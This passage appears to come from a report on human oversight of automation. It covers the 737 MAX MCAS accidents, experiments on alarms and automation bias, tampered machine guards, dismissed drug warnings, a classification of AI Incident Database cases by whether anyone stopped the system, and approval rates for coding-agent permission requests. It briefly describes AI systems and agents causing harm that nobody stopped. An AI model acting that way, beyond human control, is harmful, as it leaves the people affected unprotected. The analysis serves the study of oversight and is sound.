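The false reading also corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, so a single faulty sensor produced several alarms at once. His control column kept shaking until near the end of the flight. An anti-ice caution lit up, and the autopilot disconnect warning sounded twice while he was trying to engage the autopilot. When MCAS lowered the nose, an automatic voice called "don't sink" and the displays showed "pull up". From 05:41:21 an overspeed warning also sounded, even though the shaking column usually means an aircraft is flying too slowly. Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS. Meanwhile, the first officer was talking to air traffic control.

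### A switch that only paused the system

The captain's thumb switches interrupted MCAS while he pressed them, but it started again about five seconds after he let go because the sensor still showed a steep angle. The first activation removed 2.5 units of trim, and his two-second press restored 0.2. His nine-second press offset only the second activation. He released the switches after the ground warnings disappeared, when the stabiliser was still 3.3 units below its take-off setting.

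To counter MCAS with the trim switches, a pilot had to reverse all the nose-down trim each time the system applied it. The Lion Air captain did this for several minutes, then handed control to the first officer, who pressed the switches for shorter periods, and the aircraft dived.

On earlier 737s, pilots had a more instinctive way to stop a runaway trim motor: pulling the column in the opposite direction cut it off. MCAS was meant to work while a pilot was pulling the nose up, so Boeing disabled that cut-off whenever MCAS was active, without telling the pilots who might rely on it. Pilots who had learned on older 737s could pull hard on the column, as the Ethiopian captain did with a force of about 90 pounds, and the stabiliser would keep moving.

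### The cut-out and the wheel

The remaining stop was a pair of cut-out switches on the console between the pilots. The first officer twice suggested using them, and the captain agreed. MCAS's next command then had no effect, but the cut-out switches had cut power to the trim motor itself, so the pilots' thumb switches stopped working too. On earlier 737s, pilots could cut off the automatic trim and still use the thumb switches.

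This left the pilots with the hand wheel beside each pilot's knee, which moves the stabiliser through cables. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019), the first officer tried the trim by hand at about 05:41:46 and said eight seconds later that it was not working.

The likely reason is the load on the tail. The pilots were pulling back on the column to hold the nose up, which raised the elevator, the hinged flap on the stabiliser's rear edge. The raised elevator pressed the stabiliser against the direction in which they needed to move it. Speed made this worse, because air pressure on the tail grows with the square of airspeed. The right-hand instruments showed 267 knots when MCAS first acted and up to 375 knots later, so the pressure roughly doubled:

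(375 ÷ 267)² ≈ 2.0

The engines stayed near take-off power for most of the flight. The false airspeed had kept the flight computer from sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, and the pilots received no explicit alert about this. They could have pulled the throttles back themselves. Manuals for early 737s described another remedy, which was to briefly relax the pull on the column and turn the trim wheel while the load was reduced. But this lets the nose drop, and the aircraft was only about 1,500 feet above the airfield at the cut-out.

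For two and a half minutes the crew held the aircraft up by pulling with 80 to 110 pounds of force. The nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. Then the electric trim came back on, presumably because they wanted to use their thumb switches. They made brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds after the last one MCAS acted again. The nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it in 3.5 seconds, and the aircraft never recovered.

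### Four seconds

In certifying the MAX, Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise a false MCAS activation as a trim problem and counter it within about four seconds. A response that fast would have limited the stabiliser movement to about 1.1 units instead of 2.5. The Ethiopian crew, who had the guidance issued after the earlier accident, took 14 seconds to make their first nose-up input and 38 to reach the cut-out. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

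In a September 2019 report, American investigators criticised how Boeing had tested the assumption. Boeing's simulator sessions had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the failed sensor that might cause this. The test pilots therefore faced an unexpected trim movement without the shaking column and false airspeeds. Indonesia's investigators reached a similar conclusion and added that Boeing's assumptions had followed the industry's guidelines. Other manufacturers were using the same figures, which makes the error more worrying.

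Boeing initially held that the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser covered the failure. The Lion Air flight that reached Jakarta gives this some support, since its crew used the cut-out successfully. However, they did so only after three activations, and they had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help.

How much the pilots contributed remains in dispute. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), and Euronews (2019) groups the report's findings as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS alone. Flightradar24 notes that American and French investigators took the unusual step of publishing separate comments. The NTSB (2023) objected that the Ethiopian investigation paid too little attention to human performance. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, asked "why the flight crew failed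 to take meaningful action" (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*).

It is fair to ask what the crew could have done differently, and the high engine power is the best example. But the US agencies and Boeing have a stake in the answer, as does an Ethiopian bureau investigating the national airline. The timeline also shows that the crew found the right switches, which many crews might not have managed, and that their worst difficulties came after they used them.

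### What the redesign changed

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing announced that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to a false reading, and would never push the nose down further than pilots could counter with the control column. The version the FAA approved in November 2020 disables MCAS when the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference reached 59 degrees. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots and a working sensor disagreement alert on every MAX.

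Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but this is tolerable for MCAS because the software can switch itself off and the MAX is still flyable without it. The limit on repeated activations matters more for human control. The old MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot overrode it, while the new one stays overridden.

The hand wheel is largely unchanged, and pilots may still need to turn it together. Boeing's changes make a crew less likely to need the cut-out, but they don't make the aircraft much easier to fly once the crew has used it. Uber's changes were similar. It put a second employee back in the car and installed a camera that chimed when the driver looked away, but the changes to the brakes and software were the most likely to have saved the woman in Tempe.

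Both companies had a manual stop that would have passed an inspection in a garage or a hangar. Tapping the brake pedal disengaged Uber's system, and Boeing's cut-out switches disabled MCAS. But neither stop gave the person much control under the conditions of the accidents. Inspectors would have found this only by testing Uber's with a bored operator and 0.2 seconds' warning, and Boeing's at 330 knots with the stabiliser already out of place.

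## Experiments on how people respond to alarms and controls

Unlike accident investigators, psychologists can stage the same event with and without automation, and can count the times nothing went wrong. Much of their work has tested students at a computer for about an hour, which limits how far the numbers apply to a control room. But some experiments have tested airline pilots, radiologists and drivers on a test track, who made similar mistakes.

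### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose a danger is present on 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when a detector checks for it. The detector catches 99% of real dangers, and it gives a false alarm on 5% of the safe occasions. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Silence | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |

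The share of alarms that are real is

99 ÷ 5,094 ≈ 0.019

or about 2%. An operator who answers every alarm will find nothing wrong 98 times out of 100, even though the detector almost never misses anything.

Psychologists call this share the alarm's positive predictive value. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) point out in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that operators can learn this value from experience, but probably not the detector's technical error rates. A detector can have low error rates on its specification sheet even when most of its alarms are false. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add one real alarm in 100,000 checks. To make half the alarms real, a designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

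Reducing false alarms is difficult because a detector set to ignore borderline readings will also miss more dangers. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* notes that the problem is worse when hazards are rare and designers insist on few misses. It adds that designers don't always realise how readily false alarms lead people to ignore a system (the cry-wolf effect).

Responding to an alarm that is real 2% of the time is still worthwhile if the accident would be more than about 50 times as bad as a wasted response, as a solvent spill presumably would be in this example. But an operator has to keep making that calculation after dozens of wasted responses in a row.

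### Matching the response to the alarm

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss gave 138 students a task to perform while alarms sounded, 25, 50 or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. About 10% answered either all of the alarms or none. More urgent alarms changed response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) published the same percentages in a journal article.

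Matching sounds sensible, but it is a poor strategy if a person can't tell which alarms are true. When 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time. Answering a random 75% of them is right only

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

or 62.5% of the time, and it leaves a quarter of the real dangers without a response. If people also matched at 2%, they would ignore 98% of the real alarms. Bliss didn't test anything below 25%, so that last figure is an extrapolation.

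Manzey and colleagues put 56 students in charge of a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged faulty containers while the students also did mental arithmetic to order supplies. The share of alarms that were real was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, depending on the group, and the students could not check an alarm before answering it. By the second half of the experiment, the 10% group answered about 16% of its alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of theirs.

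Few individuals behaved like the average for the less reliable alarms, although the averages look like matching. Among the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. All-or-nothing strategies were much more common than in Bliss's experiment. Manzey and colleagues had told the students exactly how reliable the alarms were and paid them for correct decisions, which may have encouraged them to work out the odds.

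The payment scheme also made ignoring alarms more attractive than it would be in a real plant. A missed fault cost the students the same as a needless response, so ignoring an alarm that was usually false earned them more money and left them more time for arithmetic. Their behaviour was rational given those incentives, and an operator whose manager mainly notices lost production might face similar ones.

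False alarms can also slow people's responses without stopping them altogether. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were real but shifted to slow responses when only 25% were. A slow response may be as bad as none for the operator at the solvent tank, who has five minutes to close a valve.

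### Complying with an alarm and relying on its silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning. His example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot who acts when the warning comes on is complying with it, while one who does nothing because the warning is off is relying on it.

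In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, and missed dangers mainly reduce reliance. The detector in the table misses a danger only once in every 94,906 times it stays silent. An operator could reasonably come to disregard its alarms while trusting its silence completely.

The students in the simulated plant behaved in much the same way. In the three groups with the most false alarms, a green light was right between 86 and 98% of the time, and every student relied on it. Reliance fell sharply only in the group where a green light was wrong more often than right, and even there only two students treated nearly every green light as an alarm. Other experiments have found that false alarms damage both kinds of trust, so researchers still dispute how separate the two are.

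Reliance is a particular problem when someone has shelved an alarm, because the operator has learned over months that silence means the level is normal.

### Errors with an automated aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while also watching a set of gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

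The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. (Skitka also writes that the aided students caught 65% of the six, but the average implies 59%.) On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that was wrong and contradicted the gauges or the map. The aided students followed 3.92 of these instructions on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

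Skitka calls the first kind of mistake an omission error and the second a commission error, and both are forms of automation bias. In Meyer's terms, the students relied too much on the aid's silence and complied too readily with its instructions.

On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain their mistakes. They knew it was fallible and where to find the right answer, but many still didn't look. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map.

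Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpit design. That is fair for the events the aid missed, but students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for students without it. On the 88 routine events, students with the aid got about five wrong, compared with about 16 for the others. The aid is therefore an improvement if the six events it missed are ordinary gauge readings, but it may not be if they include the only overfill in a decade.

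### Drivers who watched and did not act

The students who missed events may not have been looking at the right gauge. Engineers at Volvo Cars tested whether making people look would solve the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. In two of the experiments, 76 drivers supervised a car that appeared to drive itself very reliably for half an hour. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary object. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

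Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe the final seconds in more detail. The object was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could see it briefly about 11 seconds ahead, before the car in front hid it again, and it reappeared when they were about 60 metres away. The test car travelled at up to 70 km/h and neither braked nor warned them. If it could brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 27 metres to stop, which left the driver up to

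(60 − 27) ÷ 19.4 ≈ 1.7 seconds

to begin braking, and steering was also possible. This was a tight budget, but 55 drivers managed it.

Volvo's engineers had told all the drivers that they could steer or brake at any time and that the car might not handle objects in the lane. Most drivers had received classroom training on this. Drivers who looked away too much got reminders, and some had to keep their hands on the wheel. None of this prevented the crashes, and the hands-on-wheel rule did not change how quickly drivers responded. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. All of them had reported high trust in it.

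So the drivers had a working manual stop, enough time to use it and a clear view of the danger, but they did not understand that using it was up to them. This misunderstanding lengthens t(decide) in the time budget, perhaps indefinitely, and a camera that tracks their gaze wouldn't detect it. Uber's camera might have kept its operator's eyes on the road in Tempe, but the Volvo drivers show that watching the road would not have guaranteed a response.

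A test track may exaggerate the problem, since participants may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Two staff members sat in the back seat, one of them a safety driver who was secretly controlling the car. Volvo also has an interest in how people judge its cars, although this result is unfavorable to the technology. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports a consistent result from a simulator, where drivers supervising a car that steered itself began to avoid hazards significantly later than when they drove manually.

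### Controls that do nothing

The Volvo drivers had real control and didn't use it, but people can also use a control that doesn't work and feel better for it. In an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, *The illusion of control* (2018), people browsed a Twitter feed with a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts were. Satisfaction rose by about one point on a seven-point scale even when the slider only shuffled the posts at random. Participants readily explained why posts that didn't match the setting actually did.

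This would be worrying for human oversight, because an overseer with a disconnected stop button might be satisfied that everything was under control. But the effect looks much weaker in a later experiment that Vaccaro helped to run. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 Americans browse a feed for a minute with a working control, a fake one or none. They estimate that providing a control raised satisfaction by about 0.13 points on the same seven-point scale. Smaller follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users, the group studied in the original work, also found only a small effect.

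The average effect was small partly because most people left the slider alone. Only 64 of the 226 people with the fake slider used it, and the benefit seemed limited to them. Their estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* gives another reason for caution. In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it really did make that outcome more likely.

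Comparing the fake slider with the working one is more useful for oversight. Using the working slider multiplied the odds of feeling in control by about 1.3, and using the fake one by about 1.5. Both estimates are uncertain and their ranges overlap almost completely, so there is no sign that people could feel the difference. A minute of browsing is a weak test, and an operator who presses a stop button and sees the pump keep running will notice. But most overseers rarely press the button, and until they do, their answers about feeling in control are weak evidence of whether it is connected.

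### People overseeing AI

An AI system's advice can be harder to check than an alarm, because there may be no gauge that shows the right answer. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among experienced radiologists as well as novices. They could see the image, but they had to interpret it, and a suggested rating can influence that interpretation.

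In February 2026 two academics at the Wharton business school named a more extreme version of this "cognitive surrender". According to The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, it is when a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". The Volvo drivers could at least see that the object was still there. Someone who has adopted the AI's judgement has nothing to compare it with, and so can't notice an error even with plenty of time and a working stop. Naming this behaviour doesn't establish how often it happens, which probably depends on the task and on what people lose by being wrong.

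The EDPS, which supervises data protection in EU institutions, argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It recommends that organisations presume this wherever operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This seems a sensible default, particularly for approval jobs. Amazon has reportedly begun requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The senior engineers can therefore stop a change, but as the volume of changes grows, each has less time to find a reason to do so. The experts who checked AI grading in the workshops by Faas and colleagues faced the same difficulty.

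### Students and professionals

Like the students, professional pilots in two-person crews showed automation bias in a parallel experiment that Skitka reports. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. These pilots tended to "remember" seeing indications that would have supported their decisions but had not been there. Investigators should probably bear this in mind when they rely on a crew's account of an automated warning.

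Professionals differ from students in ways that could push the results in either direction. They know their equipment and have far more to lose from an accident. But unlike the students in Skitka's experiment, they also work for an employer and may risk their careers by disagreeing with an automated aid. EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

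Events also come much faster in these experiments than in some real jobs. Skitka's students had 100 events in little more than an hour, and the simulated plant produced about six containers a minute, whereas an operator at a storage tank may wait years for a real high-level alarm. Boredom and loss of practice, which Bainbridge thought very important, hardly have time to develop in an hour, so laboratory experiments may well underestimate their effects.

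These differences make it hard to derive a failure rate for a real plant from the results, but the results do cast doubt on using one figure everywhere. Atkinson (2015) writes in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* that safety studies in the process industry often use the one-in-ten failure rate for operators without any real justification. In the simulated plant, students with the same 10% reliable alarm ignored more than 80% of alarms when they couldn't check them and very few when they could. An operator's reliability seems to depend so much on the job's design that engineers should measure it for the alarm in question where they can.

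### What helps

Telling people to be careful has often failed. In a second experiment, Skitka compared three kinds of training, with and without the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions. The 144 students worked either alone or in pairs.

| Measure | Effect on following wrong instructions | Effect on missing unannounced events |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching students about automation bias | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6 | None found |
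| Telling students that they must verify | None found | None found |
| Displaying "Verify" | None found | None found |
| Adding a second person | None found | None found |

Teaching students about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third, but the students still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six, and the training did not reduce omission errors. This may be because an instruction gives a person a chance to be suspicious, while an event that the aid misses does not.

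The result for pairs gives little reason to expect that adding a second person will solve the problem. Skitka gave the second student 75 multiplication problems in addition to the monitoring, so the experiment doesn't show what a dedicated observer could do. But in real workplaces the second person usually has other duties too, as the second employee in Uber's cars did.

Letting people check the alarm was the most successful change. Manzey and colleagues repeated their simulated-plant experiment with 80 new students, who could open a display that always showed the true state of a container. Checking took about eight seconds and took them away from their arithmetic. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, there were no longer any students who ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Almost everyone checked them instead, even in the group where 90% were false.

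As a result, students whose alarms were only 10% reliable made the right decision on 98% of them, while students whose alarms were 90% reliable did so on only 87%. The second group trusted the alarm enough to act without checking, so they also acted on some of the false ones. More reliable alarms can therefore lead to worse decisions if people stop checking them. Checking left less time for other work. In the groups whose alarms were real at most half the time, students completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

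The check also gave students more time, which a "Verify" label doesn't. A container normally moved on after five seconds, but once students opened the display, they could take as long as they needed. A plant could do the same by pausing the process while the operator checks it, much as a monitor might pause an AI agent until a supervisor has read the alert. Without the pause, a check that takes eight seconds would be useless against a hazard that gives the operator only five.

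Making alarms more laborious to check did surprisingly little harm. When a check took 14 seconds, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Giving the students another task did affect how they responded, which suggests that a busy shift is more likely than an awkward display to stop people from checking alarms.

Mosier and colleagues tested another popular remedy, accountability, and found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, and those pilots may simply have been more careful people. People made accountable by having to sign an approval form may not feel accountable.

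Airlines also train pilots in how each mode of the automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally, which addresses the loss of skill that a short experiment can't measure. For cars, Victor and colleagues recommend either designing automation that doesn't depend on the driver or making sure the driver clearly understands that it does. Their classroom training was a serious attempt to give drivers that understanding, so automation that doesn't depend on the driver looks more promising where engineers can achieve it.

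## How alarms, bypasses and stop controls are used in practice

The experiments measured how people behave for an hour or so under observation. Figures from ordinary work, covering factory machine guards, prescription warnings, aircraft landings and AI systems, suggest that bypasses, dismissed alarms and unused stops are common. These figures are harder to interpret than laboratory results because usually nobody has recorded which alarms deserved a response or which stops would have prevented harm.

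### Defeated guards in German factories

Many machine guards include an automatic stop. Opening the door of a lathe, for example, trips a switch that halts the spindle, and a worker can bypass the stop by taping the switch down. In 2004 researchers working for Germany's accident insurers studied how common such bypasses were in metalworking firms. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) defined tampering as disabling a protective device so that the machine could be used in a way its designer hadn't intended, or without the protection it needed. The average estimate from 940 questionnaires was that workers had tampered, permanently or temporarily, with almost 37% of protective devices.

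That figure is an average of opinions. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were managers and other staff attending training courses. The safety specialists who worked in the plants gave a lower estimate, just under a third. The researchers ruled out a full count because the metalworking insurers alone covered about 133,000 firms. They collected details on about 200 machines, but inspectors filled in that questionnaire only after finding a defeated device or hearing about one from staff, so the data can't be used to calculate a rate.

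A press release from the insurers, which DGUV, their umbrella organisation, still publishes, changed 37% of protective devices into 37% of machines. These are quite different quantities. If every machine had four devices and workers defeated 37% of them at random, the share of machines with at least one defeated device would be

1 − 0.63⁴ ≈ 0.84

or 84%. In reality the defeated devices are probably concentrated on particular machines, so the share would be lower.

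The insurers' institute ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022, this time online and in all industries. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* gives the answers of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. On average they estimated that workers had defeated guards on 27.2% of machines, on 17.2% only for a particular task and on 10% permanently. A permanently defeated guard also endangers people who don't know about it.

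The estimate fell from 37% to 27%, and 57% of the respondents thought tampering had declined over the previous decade. I think it probably has, but we can't tell from these surveys by how much. They used different questions and covered different industries, and the second relied on volunteers who had seen it advertised at trade fairs or on social media. In wood and metalworking, the closest match to the first survey, the second survey's estimate was 29.6% of machines. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, cites an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year from defeated guards. That figure is also uncertain, because the insurers' accident statistics had no separate code for tampering when Apfeld and colleagues examined them.

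Workers defeat guards mostly for practical reasons. When asked which tasks most often led workers to do this, 63% of the respondents named troubleshooting, 52% setting up and adjusting, and 51% repairs. In all of these, a worker may need to watch the machine move, which a closed guard prevents. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) also attributes the problem to machines that lack a safe way to do such jobs. Workers also defeat guards more often when the guards interrupt their work. About 45% of the respondents said that workers often or constantly defeated movable guards such as interlocked doors, compared with 15% for less disruptive devices such as light barriers. These are mainly safety specialists' accounts of why other people defeat guards, and the workers themselves might have put more weight on deadlines.

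Supervisors often know that guards have been bypassed. Just over half of the respondents could recall a case that a supervisor had known about, and only 17% could rule one out. Where supervisors had tolerated tampering at least once, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% elsewhere. Tampering had led to an accident at 37% of these workplaces, compared with 18% of the others. This doesn't prove that tolerance causes tampering, because a supervisor in a plant with many defeated guards has more chances to notice one. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, concludes that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are both easy to use and hard to defeat.

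A supervisor who ignores a bypass has not authorised it with the safeguards that IEC 61511 requires. Even manufacturers set a poor example, since 21% of respondents said that a manufacturer's own staff had defeated a guard during installation or servicing.

### Dismissed drug warnings

Prescribing software warns clinicians when, for example, a patient is allergic to a drug or takes another drug that might interact with it. The clinician can usually dismiss the warning and prescribe the drug anyway, which hospitals call an "override". *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that clinicians dismissed 98.9% of 101,492 allergy warnings from 2023, which averaged about 11 per patient. For interactions between drugs, *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports dismissal rates of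 up to 90%. A review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites earlier research in which the rate ranged from 49 to 96% across health systems.

These rates look terrible, but a perfect clinician could produce them too. Suppose that a share p of the warnings matter for the patient, and that clinicians dismiss every warning that doesn't matter and a share m of those that do. The dismissal rate is then

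(1 − p) + p × m

If 1.1% of the allergy warnings mattered and clinicians heeded all of those and no others, they would dismiss 98.9%. If 10% mattered, the same dismissal rate would mean that clinicians had ignored at least 89% of the important ones. Because the same rate could result from excellent judgement or reckless clicking, somebody has to check what the dismissed warnings were about.

Researchers who have done this have often blamed the warnings. The review describes a medical centre whose software produced 48 warnings per admission. A later examination found that 92% were clinically insignificant, leaving about four per admission that mattered. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer warnings. A correct warning can also be useless, for example if the doctor already knows about the drug interaction and is monitoring it. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment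 of medication CDSS alerts* found that most warnings in one system were appropriate in content but that many weren't relevant to the particular patient.

The best evidence that clinicians use judgement comes from a much narrower warning, about giving certain anti-inflammatory painkillers to patients who are genetically slow to break them down. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts* reports that clinicians dismissed 882 of 2,361 such warnings (37%) between 2020 and 2024. They dismissed 845 of 1,412 (60%) when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, but only 37 of 949 (4%) when the patient had not. The warning was the same in both cases, so the clinicians were evidently responding to something they knew about the patient. They may still have been wrong, since someone who has tolerated a painkiller before can be harmed by a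 longer course.

The allergy figures are less reassuring. Clinicians dismissed 98.5% of the warnings about life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones. Some of those allergy records may have been out of date or mistaken. In 43% of all dismissals, the clinician gave the reason "Interaction noted, will take precautions". That would be a sensible response if it were true, but it is weak evidence that anyone took precautions, because it is a stock phrase that lets a busy doctor get on with prescribing.

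At one specialist hospital, the effect of a warning depended heavily on its level. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives the number of prescriptions that the review process intercepted before they went through:

| Level of alert | Alerts | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
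| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Across all alert levels, the hospital intercepted 33% of the prescriptions that caused an alert. That total doesn't show that the reminders had almost no effect. The levels differ in seriousness as well as force, so the table doesn't show what would happen if the hospital made every reminder mandatory. Doing so would certainly hold up many harmless prescriptions.

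### Landings that pilots should have abandoned

Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation figure that pilots make the required go-around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. In a go-around, the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. An approach is unstable if, for instance, the aircraft is too fast, too high or descending too steeply when it is close to the ground.

The 3% is a share of all unstable approaches, including those that ended in a normal landing, so it doesn't have the main weakness of accident reports. It also differs from the dismissal rate for drug warnings, because doctors are supposed to judge whether each warning matters, while the airline has already made that judgement for its pilots by setting the limits in advance. The figure is therefore good evidence that crews don't follow the rule. A clearer alarm would help crews who don't notice that the approach is unstable,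 but not those who notice and expect to correct it before touchdown, and the figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Nobody has a comparable count of AI systems that went wrong without consequences. Perez used the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. That version predates the AI agent incidents of July 2026. He used 80 incidents to develop his questions, then two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the remaining 1,400 without seeing each other's answers.

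The models labeled each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where their labels differed, Perez applied rules he had written after looking at a preview of 200 incidents, except in cases involving agents or physical harm, which he decided himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

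In 972 of these (80%) nothing stopped the system. In the other 241:

- companies or other private institutions withdrew the system in 76
- government agencies ordered a stop in 58
- courts ordered one in 41
- a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34
- a technical stop built into the system worked in 32.

The 20% of incidents that count as stopped include some where the stop came much too late for the people harmed, such as Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Perez writes that withdrawing a system after a completed harm doesn't count, so a shopping centre that took its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a child is recorded as "no stop". I find it hard to see how this differs from Uber's suspension. Either way, the share of incidents in which a stop came in time to prevent the harm must be well below 20%.

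Perez also classified what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340 a stop was available and nobody used it, and in 632 a stop was possible but absent. He found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. "Available" covers legal powers as well as switches, so the 340 aren't all cases of somebody failing to press a button. Of the 632 absent stops, 506 lacked a legal or institutional authority to stop the system and 126 lacked the technology. The balance changes with how independently the system acts:

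| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | 883 | 17.6% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 22.9% | 34 | 25 |
| Agent | 120 | 31.7% | 5 | 30 |

In about 47 of the roughly 82 agent incidents where the system wasn't stopped, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 35 there was no stop, mostly because nobody had built the technology for it. Those cases fit Perez's argument that such systems need a stop outside the model, but there is little evidence for software, because 23 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. Outside the agent incidents, the share of legal gaps is high partly because of how Perez coded them. He treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that reliably screening such content in advance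 isn't technically feasible. Someone who gave that more weight would classify many of these incidents as technical gaps.

The classifications differ in reliability. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on feasibility in only 60%. Perez reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.32 for feasibility, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that coders answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 41% of the time. The split between 340 and 632 is therefore much less reliable than the total of 972. The models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

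A larger problem is that a database of harms mostly leaves out successful stops. Suppose AI systems went dangerously wrong 10,000 times, and operators stopped them in 9,000 cases that nobody reported. If the other 1,000 were all reported and 800 of them had no stop, 80% of the incidents in the database would have no stop, while the true figure would be 8%. The database accepts near misses, which helps a little, but a near miss that someone handled well rarely makes the news. Perez acknowledges this bias. His 80% describes reported harms, so it can't be used as the chance that a stop will fail.

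### Approving and interrupting coding agents

Coding agents offer better data because their developers can log uneventful actions as well as failures. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and about half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking.

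An approval rate is very weak evidence about oversight, for the same reason as the dismissal rate for drug warnings. Most commands are routine, so even a very careful user should approve nearly all of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous, and the user rejects 30. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 include all five dangerous requests or none of them.

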